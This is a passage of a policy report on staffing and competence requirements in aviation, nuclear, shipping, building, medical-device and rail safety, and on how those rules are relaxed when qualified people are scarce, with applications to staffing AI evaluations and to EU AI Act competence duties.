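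The nursing evidence makes it likely that minimum staffing saves lives, at least where hospitals can find the nurses. Queensland's hospitals evidently could find many of them, since the number of hospitals with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21 out of 36. A hospital that could not recruit might close beds instead, and a study of admitted patients would not count the people who waited at home.

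### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The plane had slowed so much that its stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column, warned of a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled it up. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in its *Colgan Findings* (2022) that pulling up made the wing stall.

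In 2010 Congress passed a law that raised the entry requirement for first officers, who fly alongside the captain. Since August 2013 they have needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Before that, they could qualify with as few as 190 hours, according to The Air Current. Military pilots can get the certificate with 750 hours, graduates with a bachelor's degree from an approved aviation programme with 1,000, and those with a two-year aviation degree with 1,250.

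The Colgan pilots would have easily met the hours requirement. The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*. The captain already held the certificate that the new law required, but the first officer would have had to obtain it.

The NTSB found that both pilots were properly certificated and qualified under the rules of the time, and attributed the accident to problems that an hours requirement does not address. The captain had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and his weaknesses persisted. Colgan's electronic training records were not detailed enough to reveal his pattern of unsatisfactory performance, and the company did not use all the available information when judging whether the crew were suitable. Airline training at the time did not fully prepare pilots for an unexpected stall. Both pilots were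 probably tired, though the investigators could not determine how much this mattered. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed and their failure to follow the ban on unrelated conversation during critical parts of a flight.

The same law ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to study and make rules on stall recovery, remedial training and professional development. These fit the accident much better than the 1,500-hour requirement does. Halldale's *Can We End The 1500-Hour Charade?*, an opinion piece from a publisher on aviation training, points out that the NTSB never recommended 1,500 hours. The requirement could still prevent other accidents, but the Colgan crash is weak evidence for it.

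### Hours, training results and the two sides' cases

The pilots' unions argue that nothing replaces time in the air. A pilot with 1,500 hours of flying has probably dealt with bad weather, equipment faults and unplanned decisions. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the crew landed safely, and ALPA (2025), the largest US pilots' union, credited their training and "extensive experience". ALPA was defending two-pilot crews, but the argument about unforeseen emergencies also applies to hours requirements. An hours requirement is also harder to weaken, because an airline desperate for pilots can make its own course easier to pass but cannot easily add hours to an applicant's record.

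Regional airlines, which fly shorter routes and hire many pilots early in their careers, argue that the 1,500-hour rule uses the wrong measure of competence. An aspiring pilot often builds hours by teaching beginners in small aircraft, where she may repeat the same exercises while her skills with instruments and crew procedures fade. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) estimates the cost of qualifying at $80,000 to $100,000 or more, which keeps some capable people out. Both sides also have money at stake, since a stricter rule makes pilots scarcer, strengthening their union in pay negotiations and raising the regional airlines' labor costs.

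The airlines' best evidence comes from the Pilot Source Study, a series that compares new pilots' backgrounds with their results in airline training. The *2015 Pilot Source Study* summarises the 2012 round, which covered 4,024 pilots hired by seven regional airlines between 2005 and 2011. The pilots who needed less extra training and more often completed the course included those with 1,001 to 1,500 flight hours, graduates of accredited flight programmes, and those with a flight instructor's certificate. In the 2010 round, which covered 2,156 pilots from six other regional airlines, those with 500 to 1,000 hours had done better. The two rounds had similar results for most aspects of a pilot's background but not for hours, which suggests that hours alone are a poor guide.

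In the 2018 round, pilots did better if they joined an airline within five years of graduating, according to the Regional Airline Association. Pilots who had entered through the 750-hour military route or the 1,000-hour degree route also did better on average. In another comparison, pilots hired after the rule took effect had significantly more hours than those hired before, yet needed additional training more often and were less likely to complete it. Those results might not be representative of other regional airlines.

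These results fit the regional airlines' argument, but selection could explain much of them. Before 2013, an airline could reject a 600-hour applicant it had doubts about, so the 600-hour pilots it hired were probably unusually good for their experience. Pilots with 3,000 hours may have applied to regional airlines because better-paying airlines had turned them down. If airlines were hiring rapidly after 2013, they may also have accepted weaker candidates at every level of experience. The 2012 sample was a convenience sample, commissioned by people from the industry and aviation schools.

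The studies also measure performance in training, where recent flight school graduates may do well because they are used to lessons and simulators. This doesn't tell us how they will respond to a real emergency five years later. The unions point to US airlines' very good safety record after 2013, but the airlines also went without a fatal passenger crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule. New training requirements, better fatigue rules and safer aircraft arrived in the same period, so nobody can isolate the effect of the hours.

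The reduced-hour routes are probably the most defensible part of the rule, because they let structured training replace some flying time. However many hours the law requires, an airline could still test for the weaknesses the NTSB found in the captain, such as his handling of an unexpected stall. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that regional airlines backed Republic Airways' request for an exemption and that pilot groups opposed it. Congress kept the 1,500-hour requirement when it reauthorised the FAA in 2024.

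### How a strict rule can cause harm

Economists have long worried that a rule meant to raise quality can make the public less safe by leaving too few people to do the work. The standard example comes from a 1981 article by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston, *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received*, which found that American states with stricter licensing of electricians had fewer electricians per capita and more deaths from accidental electrocution.

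The suggested mechanism is that a harder exam or a longer apprenticeship reduces the number of electricians who qualify, which raises prices and makes customers wait longer. Some customers would then put up with old wiring, hire someone without a licence, or do the job themselves. Even if the remaining electricians were excellent, they would not be doing the most dangerous work.

Suppose electricians do 100 wiring jobs and leave a dangerous fault in two of them. A stricter licence cuts their fault rate to 1 per cent, but higher prices lead householders to do 20 of the jobs themselves, with faults in 8 per cent. The electricians now leave 0.8 faults on average and the householders 1.6, a total of 2.4. With these invented numbers, the stricter licence reduces total faults only if householders take over fewer than about 14 of the 100 jobs. A licensing board that looked only at licensed electricians'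 work would see the fault rate halve and consider the rule a success.

The first steps of this argument are fairly uncontroversial. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that analysts have long held that licensing laws which restrict the supply of labour raise wages. The link to electrocutions is much less secure, because it is a correlation between states. States with many farms could have few electricians and many accidents with machinery or overhead lines, whatever their licensing laws. A state could also have tightened its rules because too many people were being electrocuted. And the death of a power company's own worker is not evidence about customers who could not find an electrician.

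Better evidence would come from following the same states as their rules changed and checking whether faults in home wiring rose after the supply of electricians fell. The bureau says that state licensing of electricians grew significantly from 1992 to 2007, so there were changes to study. Carroll and Gaston's result is a good reason to count the jobs that go undone because of a rule, but it can't establish by itself that strict licensing causes deaths.

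The effect also depends on what people are allowed to do when they can't find a qualified person. Householders can often do their own wiring. Passengers who lose a regional flight may drive, which is more dangerous than flying. If an AI law allowed only certified specialists to test models but let developers release untested ones, a shortage of specialists could lead developers to skip testing, much as a shortage of electricians can lead householders to do their own wiring. If the law also forbade the release of untested models, the shortage would delay releases, which is expensive but much less dangerous, provided developers obey.

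### The missing bolts at Boeing

Even a well-chosen requirement works only if the qualified person is there when the work happens. The Alaska Airlines accident of January 2024 is an unusually clear example, because Boeing had a rule about who could do the job. The aircraft lost a door plug, a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. All four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

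NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023. Workers needed to open the door plug to replace faulty rivets beside it. Only the door team could do this, and only one of its 24 members had experience removing a plug, according to Good Morning America. He was on leave on 18 and 19 September. A senior manager concluded that nobody suitable was available and that the work would have to wait.

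Somebody opened the plug anyway on the morning of the 18th. None of the door team members on duty had ever opened one, and nobody the investigators questioned said they knew who had done it. No one created a removal record, which should have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and required an inspection. The plug was closed the next evening, when no member of the door team was on duty. Other workers then covered the area with insulation. An inspector signed off the rivets but had no document showing that the plug also needed checking.

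This relaxation was practical, since the door team had almost no experience with plugs left. Being on the team was also weak evidence that someone was competent at this task. The NTSB interviewed five members. One had about 25 years' experience with the aircraft's doors, and the other four each had less than two. They had learned mainly on the job, and Boeing had no list of the tasks they needed to master, did not grade them and kept no record of what each had practised.

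On-the-job training works badly for rare tasks unless somebody plans for them. From 2022 to September 2023, Boeing's factory recorded opening or removing door plugs on only six aircraft, while building at least 30 a month. A newcomer could work there for a year and never see it done. The instructions would not have helped much either, since the document on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years.

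The problem came partly from a loss of experienced people. Boeing had cut its workforce after two fatal crashes and again during the pandemic, and then hired many people with no manufacturing background to raise production. The NTSB says a relatively inexperienced workforce can still meet safety standards with comprehensive training, clear guidance and effective oversight, so it does not think inexperience alone explains the accident. It criticizes Boeing for never assessing the effects of losing experienced people, and so missing the chance to put those protections in place.

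Time pressure may have made matters worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers told investigators they felt pushed to work too fast and had to do jobs they were not qualified for. The investigators could not establish what pressure, if any, the person who opened the plug was under. But the sequence shows what an organisation needs in order to benefit from one person's competence. The experienced mechanic had to be on duty, or the job had to wait for him. A less experienced colleague needed supervision from someone who had done the job before. The inspector needed a record of what had changed, and the manager who said the work must wait needed a way to enforce that.

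After the accident, Boeing allowed only people who had completed new training to create removal records. It also began designing backup devices that would hold the plug even without its bolts and prevent workers from fitting the wall panels until the devices were engaged. Like the self-cooling reactor, this design would depend less on the person doing the job.

### Authority at NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch, and the damage let in hot gas during re-entry. Engineers who suspected damage asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

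The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported later that year, found that NASA had reduced its safety staff in the preceding years and shifted more responsibility to contractors. Budget cuts were at least partly responsible, so this fits an employer choosing not to fund posts better than it fits a shortage of candidates. The board also found that the safety staff at important meetings were passive and failed to voice the engineers' doubts. Their funding depended on the shuttle programme, whose decisions they were supposed to question.

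More safety officers in the same position might not have made much difference. The engineers had the technical knowledge to see the danger, as did the testers who thought OpenAI's ChatGPT update felt wrong, but neither group could stop the decision. So the board recommended that an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, control the programme's technical requirements and any waivers of them. Authority to stop work does little good if the person who uses it could lose her budget or job for doing so.

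Accident investigations explain a single case in detail, but they cannot show how common the cause is. Other organisations may have had passive safety staff or poor training records for years without an accident. The Boeing and NASA reports are strong evidence that competent individuals can fail to protect an organisation, but they provide little evidence of how much any particular remedy would reduce the risk.

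### The British nuclear baseline

British nuclear sites have to carry out the kind of assessment that Boeing omitted. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the country's nuclear regulator, attaches standard conditions to each site licence. Several of them concern people:

- Condition 10 requires suitable training for everyone on site with responsibility for operations that may affect safety, as ONR sets out.
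- Condition 12 requires arrangements to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people do such work.
- Condition 26 deals with control and supervision. ONR tells its inspectors to check that the site has enough qualified people to do the work itself and to oversee contractors.
- Condition 36 requires adequate resources and control over any change to the organisation that may affect safety.

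The central document is the nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes it as a site's means of demonstrating that its structure, staffing and competencies are, and remain, suitable and sufficient to manage nuclear safety. The site has to work out which posts matter for safety, what the people in them must be able to do, and how many of those people it needs. It can then check proposed cuts against the baseline. Without one, a manager can cut a post that looks idle and learn only in an emergency why it was needed.

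Suppose a site employs four specialists in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions and wants to save money by cutting one post. It first has to establish what the four of them do, including work that seldom appears in a schedule, such as answering questions at night or spotting errors in a contractor's calculations. It then has to show that three people could do this work even when one is ill and another is on holiday. Anyone who will take over some of the duties has to be trained and assessed before the post is cut. The site might find that three specialists are enough if it stops one kind of operation, or that it needs all four.

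The amount of scrutiny depends on how much harm a badly planned change could do. Moving a receptionist needs little analysis, but cutting the only team that understands a certain hazard needs a documented safety case. The regulator, ONR, can order a site to halt a change. It also gives its inspectors guidance for judging whether a site's arrangements for managing change are adequate and whether the site follows them. The rules cover resources as well as the organisation chart, so a site cannot avoid them by keeping posts on the chart but leaving them empty.

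Nobody can measure the effect of these rules as McHugh and colleagues measured Queensland's, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare and every British site has to follow the rules. The case for them therefore rests on reasoning from accidents. The Safety Directors' Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group*, an industry body, says a lack of organisational capability is a common theme in major accidents, citing the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Fukushima nuclear accident. That is plausible, although investigators can find organisational weaknesses in most places if they look hard enough. Each site also writes its own baseline, so a site that sets it too low could approve a dangerous cut and still complete all the required paperwork.

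A baseline is more useful against a planned cut than an unexpected loss. If two of the four specialists resign in the same month, the site's managers will know what has been lost and which work to stop, but replacing the specialists may still take years.

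## What happens to the rules when qualified people are scarce

A nuclear site that loses two of its four specialists can stop the work they did, but stopping is expensive, and employers and governments usually look for an alternative. They can exempt a named person from the requirement, lower it for everyone, or postpone it. They can keep the requirement and get more work from their existing staff. They can also do less of the work or automate part of it, much as NuScale's self-cooling reactor took over tasks from its operators.

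Exemptions, lower thresholds and postponements normally relax the rules formally, while stretching the existing staff usually relaxes them only in practice. Outsiders may not learn that staff were stretched until after an accident.

### Exempting one person on one ship

Officers on merchant ships need certificates for their posts under the *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers 1978* (STCW, 1978), a treaty from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency. If a ship's second engineer falls ill in a foreign port and nobody else on board has the right certificate, Article VIII lets the country where the ship is registered issue a dispensation so that another crew member can fill the post temporarily.

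The conditions for a dispensation are strict, and European law repeats them almost word for word in *Article 16 Dispensation*. A dispensation requires "exceptional necessity", and the authority must believe that it will not endanger people, property or the environment. It covers one named seafarer on one named ship for at most six months. The seafarer must be qualified enough to fill the post safely, and a master or chief engineer can get a dispensation only in cases of force majeure. *STCW Dispensations*, guidance from the ship registry Maritime Cook Islands, allows a seafarer to move up only one grade.

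The rule does not cover a general shortage of engineers. In a published answer to an engineer whose next ship must carry a second engineer with a higher certificate than his, the Cayman Islands Shipping Registry says that "a continuing difficulty to crew a vessel with fully-qualified personnel" does not qualify. The Cook Islands registry takes the same position. A company that repeatedly fails to find second engineers therefore has to pay more, train its own or leave the ship in port. The weak point is that registries decide what counts as exceptional while competing for shipowners' business.

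Countries must also report their dispensations to IMO soon after the start of each year. IMO's secretariat passes the reports to a sub-committee, as it did for 2005 in *Dispensations issued under Article VIII of the STCW Convention* (2006). The reports can show that a country grants far more dispensations than others with similar fleets, but finding out whether dispensations make ships less safe would require comparing accident rates.

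### Giving inspectors 13 more weeks

Building inspectors in England got more time to meet new competence rules. The Building Safety Act 2022 followed the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Anyone who checks that construction work meets the building regulations now has to register with the Building Safety Regulator in a class that matches their assessed competence. The original deadline for registering with the regulator, then part of HSE, was 6 April 2024.

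As the date approached, the industry warned that too few inspectors would be registered in time. *Building safety*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, reported fears that building control in England "could effectively shut down". In March the regulator gave experienced inspectors who had not completed their assessment another 13 weeks, until 6 July. When it announced the extension, HSE cited the industry's concern about the number of inspectors and the possible effect on construction, and said there would be no further extension.

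Most of the missing inspectors were probably already working but did not yet have an assessment result. The thirteen-week extension gave them time to sit an assessment, but it would have done little about a shortage of skilled people, because training an inspector takes far longer. The main safeguard was that only existing building control professionals who met set criteria could use the extension. The regulator also enforced the second deadline in July, as it had said it would. Inside Housing's *BSR confirms some inspectors will need to work under supervision* reports that inspectors who had missed that deadline had to work under supervision.

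By 30 July, 4,049 inspectors had registered in England and Wales, according to The Construction Index's *Regulator encouraged by building control registrations*. There were 1,971 trainees, 1,614 ordinary registered inspectors and 464 specialists. Almost half were therefore trainees, with only about one qualified inspector to supervise each. Some of the trainees may have been experienced people in Wales, where the transition ran until October, as Specification Online's *Registration of building inspectors grows, reports BSR* (2024) notes. The register also can't show whether inspectors missed more faults during the 13 weeks.

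### Giving medical device makers four more years

The European Union postponed a similar duty for much longer. Regulation 2017/745 required manufacturers to have many medical devices reassessed against stricter rules by "notified bodies", organisations that national authorities designate to check devices before sale. The EU had adopted the stricter rules partly because of a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Certificates under the older rules were due to lapse by 26 May 2024.

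When the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023, there were 36 notified bodies for the new rules. By October 2022 they had received roughly 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. The Commission argued that patients could lose devices they depended on, and blamed both the notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers who had not prepared. Regulation 2023/607 then moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

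The extension applied only if the device kept meeting the old rules, posed no unacceptable risk, and had no significant changes to its design or purpose. The manufacturer also had to apply for the new assessment by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024, or it would lose the extension.

Patients kept access to their devices, but some of those devices stayed on sale for years without meeting the stricter rules, and it's hard to measure which effect was larger. Repeated delays also give manufacturers reason to expect more. The EU postponed its parallel rules for laboratory tests in 2022 and again in 2024. England's regulator avoided this problem by refusing a second extension, although its shortage was also easier to fix.

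### Hiring from a smaller pool

An employer can lower its standards without changing any rule by accepting people it would have turned away when more qualified applicants were available. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show how much this matters.

Suppose an AI institute wants to hire 100 people to test models. Half of the applicants are competent, and the institute's selection test has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance. (A correlation of 0 would make the test useless, and 1 would mean that it ranked everyone perfectly.) The institute hires from the highest score down until it has filled the posts.

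| Applicants for 100 posts | Share hired | Competent hires | Other hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 84 | 16 |
| 200 | 50% | 67 | 33 |
| 125 | 80% | 57 | 43 |
| 100 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

These figures assume that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and that "competent" means being in the better half of applicants. If the correlation is *r*, an applicant who scores *x* standard deviations above average is competent with probability Φ(*rx*/√(1 − *r*²)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*. With *r* = 0.5 this is Φ(0.577*x*). The top 10 per cent of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above average, which gives 84 per cent. (Averaging over each of their scores separately gives almost the same answer.)

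Among the top half, the competent share is exactly 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, or two thirds. If the institute takes the top 80 per cent, it rejects the bottom fifth, of whom only about 22 per cent are competent. The competent share among the rest is therefore (50 − 0.2 × 22)/80, or 57 per cent.

The number of unsuitable hires rises from 16 to 43 even though neither the test nor the applicants have got worse. A better test would not help much by then, because if 125 people apply and half of them are competent, even a perfect test would identify only 62 or 63 competent people. The institute would have to fill the other posts with people who can't do the job.

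It could set a pass mark instead. If it required a score that only a tenth of applicants reach, it would hire 12 or 13 of the 125, and about 84 per cent of them would still be competent. The other posts would stay empty, and empty posts are much easier to notice than unsuitable staff.

The real effect of a shortage could be larger or smaller than this. If other employers have already hired the best candidates, fewer than half of those left may be competent. Training and probation reduce the effect, since some weak recruits improve and others leave before they do any harm.

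### Letting 18-year-olds drive trains

The same arithmetic supports dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance, because a larger pool of applicants lets an employer be more selective. The British rail industry made roughly this argument for lowering the minimum age of train drivers from 20 to 18. *The rail industry implementation plan for lowering minimum train driver age* (2026) describes the old limit as an "unnecessary restriction on the pool of applicants".

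There was evidence of a shortage of train drivers. The average driver was 48, and the Department for Transport estimated that just over 8,000 were between 50 and 60, according to RAIL's *RSSB backs calls for lowering age for train drivers* (2024). RailUK's *Minimum age for train drivers lowered to 18* attributes 87 per cent of the cancellations made the night before a service to a shortage of drivers, and adds that the railway relies too much on drivers working on their rest days. The competence requirement held in those cases, because operators cancelled the trains when they had no qualified driver.

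The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, studied whether lowering the minimum age for train drivers would be safe, and concluded that the existing training, competence and safety systems were good enough for younger drivers. RSSB's *Minimum age of train drivers* also notes that other European countries already let people drive domestic trains at 18. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how safely they drive. The rail regulator, ORR, supported the lower age after a review of the licensing rules had found a case for reform. The government published its response in May 2025 and laid the legislation in February 2026, intending it to take effect on 30 June.

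The shortage was only one of the official reasons for the change. The industry also wanted a younger and more diverse workforce, and the government wanted to open the job to school leavers. If drivers had been plentiful, the age limit might well have stayed, because there would have been little reason to examine it. But RSSB's finding, if correct, would justify the change even with plenty of drivers. A shortage can be a good reason to review a requirement, as long as somebody then finds out what effect the requirement had.

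It is too early to compare the younger drivers' safety record with that of their colleagues. The change may also ease the shortage less than its supporters hope. More applicants would help operators that can't fill their training places. Other operators have a backlog of people waiting for training, so more applicants would give them a better choice of trainees but no more drivers until they could train people faster.

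### Stretching America's air traffic controllers

The FAA sets a staffing target for each of its 313 air traffic control facilities. In the 2024 financial year, 31 per cent of the facilities were more than 10 per cent below target, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a study Congress requested. Between 2010 and 2024, the controller workforce shrank by 13 per cent while traffic grew by 4 per cent.

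Much of this happened because, from 2013 to 2023, the FAA hired only about two thirds of the controllers its own model called for. The National Academies mostly blame constraints from outside the agency, including government shutdowns and the pandemic. New recruits take an average of at least 4.8 years to get from a tentative job offer to full certification at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and about 5.5 years at the largest airport facilities. The main obstacle to faster training has been a lack of former controllers willing to teach.

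The FAA has since increased hiring, taking on 2,235 trainees in the 2026 financial year (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). But in 2025 it hired 2,028 people and grew by only 568, because 1,460 others retired, resigned, failed their training or left for other reasons.

### A smaller target

In May 2026 a new FAA plan cut the national target for certified air traffic controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, as AIN (2026) reported. About 11,000 were at work in April, so the lower target reduced the official shortage from roughly 3,600 to 1,600 without adding certified controllers.

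Most of the cut comes from a lower "availability factor", which is roughly the number of controllers the FAA must employ for each one that the traffic requires, since people also train, take leave and do other duties. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* lowers this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. Multiplying the old target by 1.87/2.14 gives about 12,790, so the new factor would account for nearly nine tenths of the reduction. The plan also introduces a measure of staffing strength that counts each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller.

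The FAA (2026) says it based the new target on the National Academies' findings. Their study gives some support for a lower figure. The Academies preferred the FAA's traditional staffing model to one developed jointly with the controllers' union, which produces higher targets and probably overestimates the time controllers spend away from traffic. But they also warned that the traditional model may underestimate that time, and they could not confirm that either model is accurate. The union, NATCA (2025), rejects the study and considers the traditional model the root cause of the staffing crisis. It put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers in 2025. FLYING reports that the union had no part in the new plan.

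The agency formally relaxed a staffing requirement, citing a more accurate model. It isn't clear whether it would have kept the old target if controllers had been plentiful. The old target may have been too high. But an agency that can revise a target it is missing has an obvious temptation to lower it, so independent evidence that the new target is safe would be valuable.

### Six-day weeks

The FAA relied on overtime while it was short of staff. Annual overtime per controller rose by 308 per cent between 2010 and 2024, to an average of 167 hours (Shepardson, 2025, *FAA air traffic overtime costs soar as hiring lags, report says*). The FAA says recent levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime" and that chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout.

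The National Academies found only a weak link between the shortage and the overtime. Facilities at least 15 per cent below their staffing target used the most overtime, at 9 to 12 per cent of hours worked, but those more than 15 per cent above target still used 6 or 7 per cent. At 71 facilities, traffic had fallen since 2019 and staffing had improved, but overtime per controller rose by an average of 82 per cent.

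The control tower in Columbus, Ohio, was one of them. An efficient schedule would have needed 18 controllers on a Monday, but the tower rostered 27. Some controllers complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the extra day. This is a practical relaxation without a shortage, since the controllers got less rest even though the tower had enough people. The FAA has no automated tools for efficient scheduling, and managers draw up the rosters by hand.

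Better schedules could therefore relieve some of the strain. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and the FAA believes modern scheduling could raise this to more than five. AVweb's *Senators Press FAA Over Controller Pay Raise* reports that two senators, Tammy Duckworth and Dick Durbin, objected that demanding more work from tired controllers would drive them away and undermine safety. Both sides could be right, because a fifth hour of traffic is much easier for someone who no longer works six days a week. AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* reports that in October 2026 the agency and the union agreed on a 2.8 per cent pay rise, along with time tracking, new scheduling guidelines and priority for transfers to short-staffed facilities.

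Nobody has established how much safety suffered. In 2023 there were 8.59 cases per million flights in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, 17 per cent fewer than before the pandemic. The rate of serious incidents on runways was about the same as before. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they don't compare well-staffed facilities with understaffed ones. A 2014 National Academies study called for that research. The FAA collected data on incidents, but the 2025 study still could not separate the effect of understaffing from that of shift patterns that leave controllers tired at any staffing level.

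### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Many people suspected a shortage of controllers. One controller was directing both the airport's planes and the helicopters passing through, though the tower could have assigned the helicopters to a colleague.

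The DCA control tower was below its staffing target, but it had enough people on the night of the midair collision. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that investigators concluded a staff shortage was not the reason positions were combined, because the supervisor could have chosen to staff them separately. All the controllers on duty were properly certified.

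The investigators found that combining the positions made the accident more likely. About 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was responsible for seven planes and five helicopters. Some minutes earlier he had felt "a little overwhelmed" and had thought of asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left. The supervisor told investigators that there had been no need to split them, because they had only one helicopter at a time. He had been supervising for more than two hours, and no rule entitled supervisors to the breaks that controllers get.

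An automated alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, but it did not make up for the controller's workload. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but he did not give either crew the standard safety alert. According to the investigators, asking the question took less effort than giving the safety alert, which would have required him to work out the traffic's position and tell the pilots what to do.

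NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach as the first cause. It also lists the tower team's workload as a cause, and an arrival rate that regularly strained the tower's staff as a contributing factor. The strain may have made combined controller positions seem normal even on nights with enough staff, but this is a guess. The investigators could not find out why the positions were combined that day, because in June 2024 the tower had dropped the requirement to record the reason. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require such records at every tower, and to limit the number of airline flights at the airport in each half-hour, which would reduce the work to fit the available staff.

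### What makes a relaxation controlled

The developer could use something like a shipping dispensation for the network engineer who offered to approve an AI test environment while the authorised approver was on holiday. It would name him, the one environment he may approve and the date his authority ends. Someone outside the team waiting for the evaluation would decide whether to grant it, after testing whether he could find a few planted leaks. The developer would allow no dispensations for its most capable models, for the same reason shipping authorities almost never grant one to a master. It would also log each dispensation, and if it was granting one every week, it would know it needed a second approver.

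The Washington tower's procedures specified hours when the helicopter position should normally be separate, but they let the supervisor combine it with another position at his discretion, for as long as he liked and without recording why. Supervisors need some discretion because traffic changes by the minute. But the tower had no rule requiring them to split the positions when traffic grew, and no record that would have shown managers how often they combined them.

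An end date is appropriate when a rule is relaxed to cover a temporary shortage. A permanent change, such as the lower minimum age for train drivers or the smaller staffing target for air traffic controllers, needs evidence beforehand that the old requirement contributed little to safety. RSSB studied that question before the government lowered the age, but the FAA still has no good measure of how staffing affects safety. The FAA's new target is therefore the riskier change, even if it turns out to be right.

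The argument for these controls is mostly common sense, since their effect would be hard to test. Authorities that write careful exemptions probably also run safer systems in other ways, so comparing accident rates would not isolate the effect of the exemptions. Written controls can also fail if the authority grants "exceptional" dispensations to anyone who asks.

Some rules hold despite a shortage. Registries turn down shipowners who merely find it hard to recruit, England's regulator enforced its second deadline, and Congress kept the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots. In contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has an exception for developers that cannot find suitable outside evaluators.

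It's easier to keep to a rule when the work can wait. A train without a qualified driver can stay in the depot, but aircraft already in the air need a controller, however few are on duty. An AI company can postpone an evaluation or a release until a qualified person is free, but it has to keep monitoring a model that millions of people are already using, unless it is willing to switch the model off. Companies are therefore more likely to relax the rules in practice for monitoring.

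| Case | Requirement | Evidence of shortage | Relaxation and official reason | Safeguard | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's officers | A certificate for the post | One vacancy at a time; general recruiting trouble does not count | Exemption for "exceptional necessity" | Named person and ship, six months at most, adequate qualifications | Yearly reports to IMO on use; no measure of safety |
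| English building inspectors, 2024 | Registration after a competence assessment | Industry warnings of too few registered inspectors | 13-week delay to avoid disrupting construction | Experienced inspectors only; no second extension | 4,049 registered in England and Wales, almost half of them trainees |
| EU medical devices, 2023 | Reassessment under stricter rules | About 8,000 applications and 2,000 certificates | Delay to 2027 or 2028 to keep devices available | No significant changes to the device; deadlines for applying | Devices stayed on sale; net effect on patients unclear |
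| British train drivers, 2026 | Minimum age of 20 | Average age of 48; 87% of night-before cancellations | Minimum age of 18, for more applicants and a younger workforce | Existing training and assessment; prior safety research | Too early to tell |
| US controllers, overtime | A staffing target for each facility | 31% of facilities more than 10% below target | Overtime up 308% per controller, to cover staffing shortfalls | Rest rules, which the FAA has recently tightened | Weak link between overtime and understaffing; safety effect unknown |
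| US controllers, 2026 target | 14,633 certified controllers | About 11,000 at work | Target of 12,563, from a model the FAA calls more accurate | Continued hiring; planned scheduling tools | Official gap down from about 3,600 to 1,600 |
| Washington tower, 2025 | Separate helicopter position at set hours | Below target, but enough staff that night | Combined positions; no recorded reason | Supervisor's judgement | Higher workload, which contributed to a collision that killed 67 |

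## Competence duties in AI law and technical standards

The exception for AI developers that cannot find outside evaluators is one of several EU competence rules. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets competence requirements for four groups: ordinary staff who work with AI, people who oversee high-risk systems, the bodies that assess those systems, and the officials who enforce the law. A voluntary code of practice adds criteria for people who evaluate the most capable models. Most of these rules describe competence with words such as "sufficient" or "necessary", so the effect of a talent shortage depends on who decides what those words mean.

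The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. A firm that makes software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore has little bearing on who may train a model or approve the isolation of a test environment.

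### From "sufficient" literacy to supporting measures

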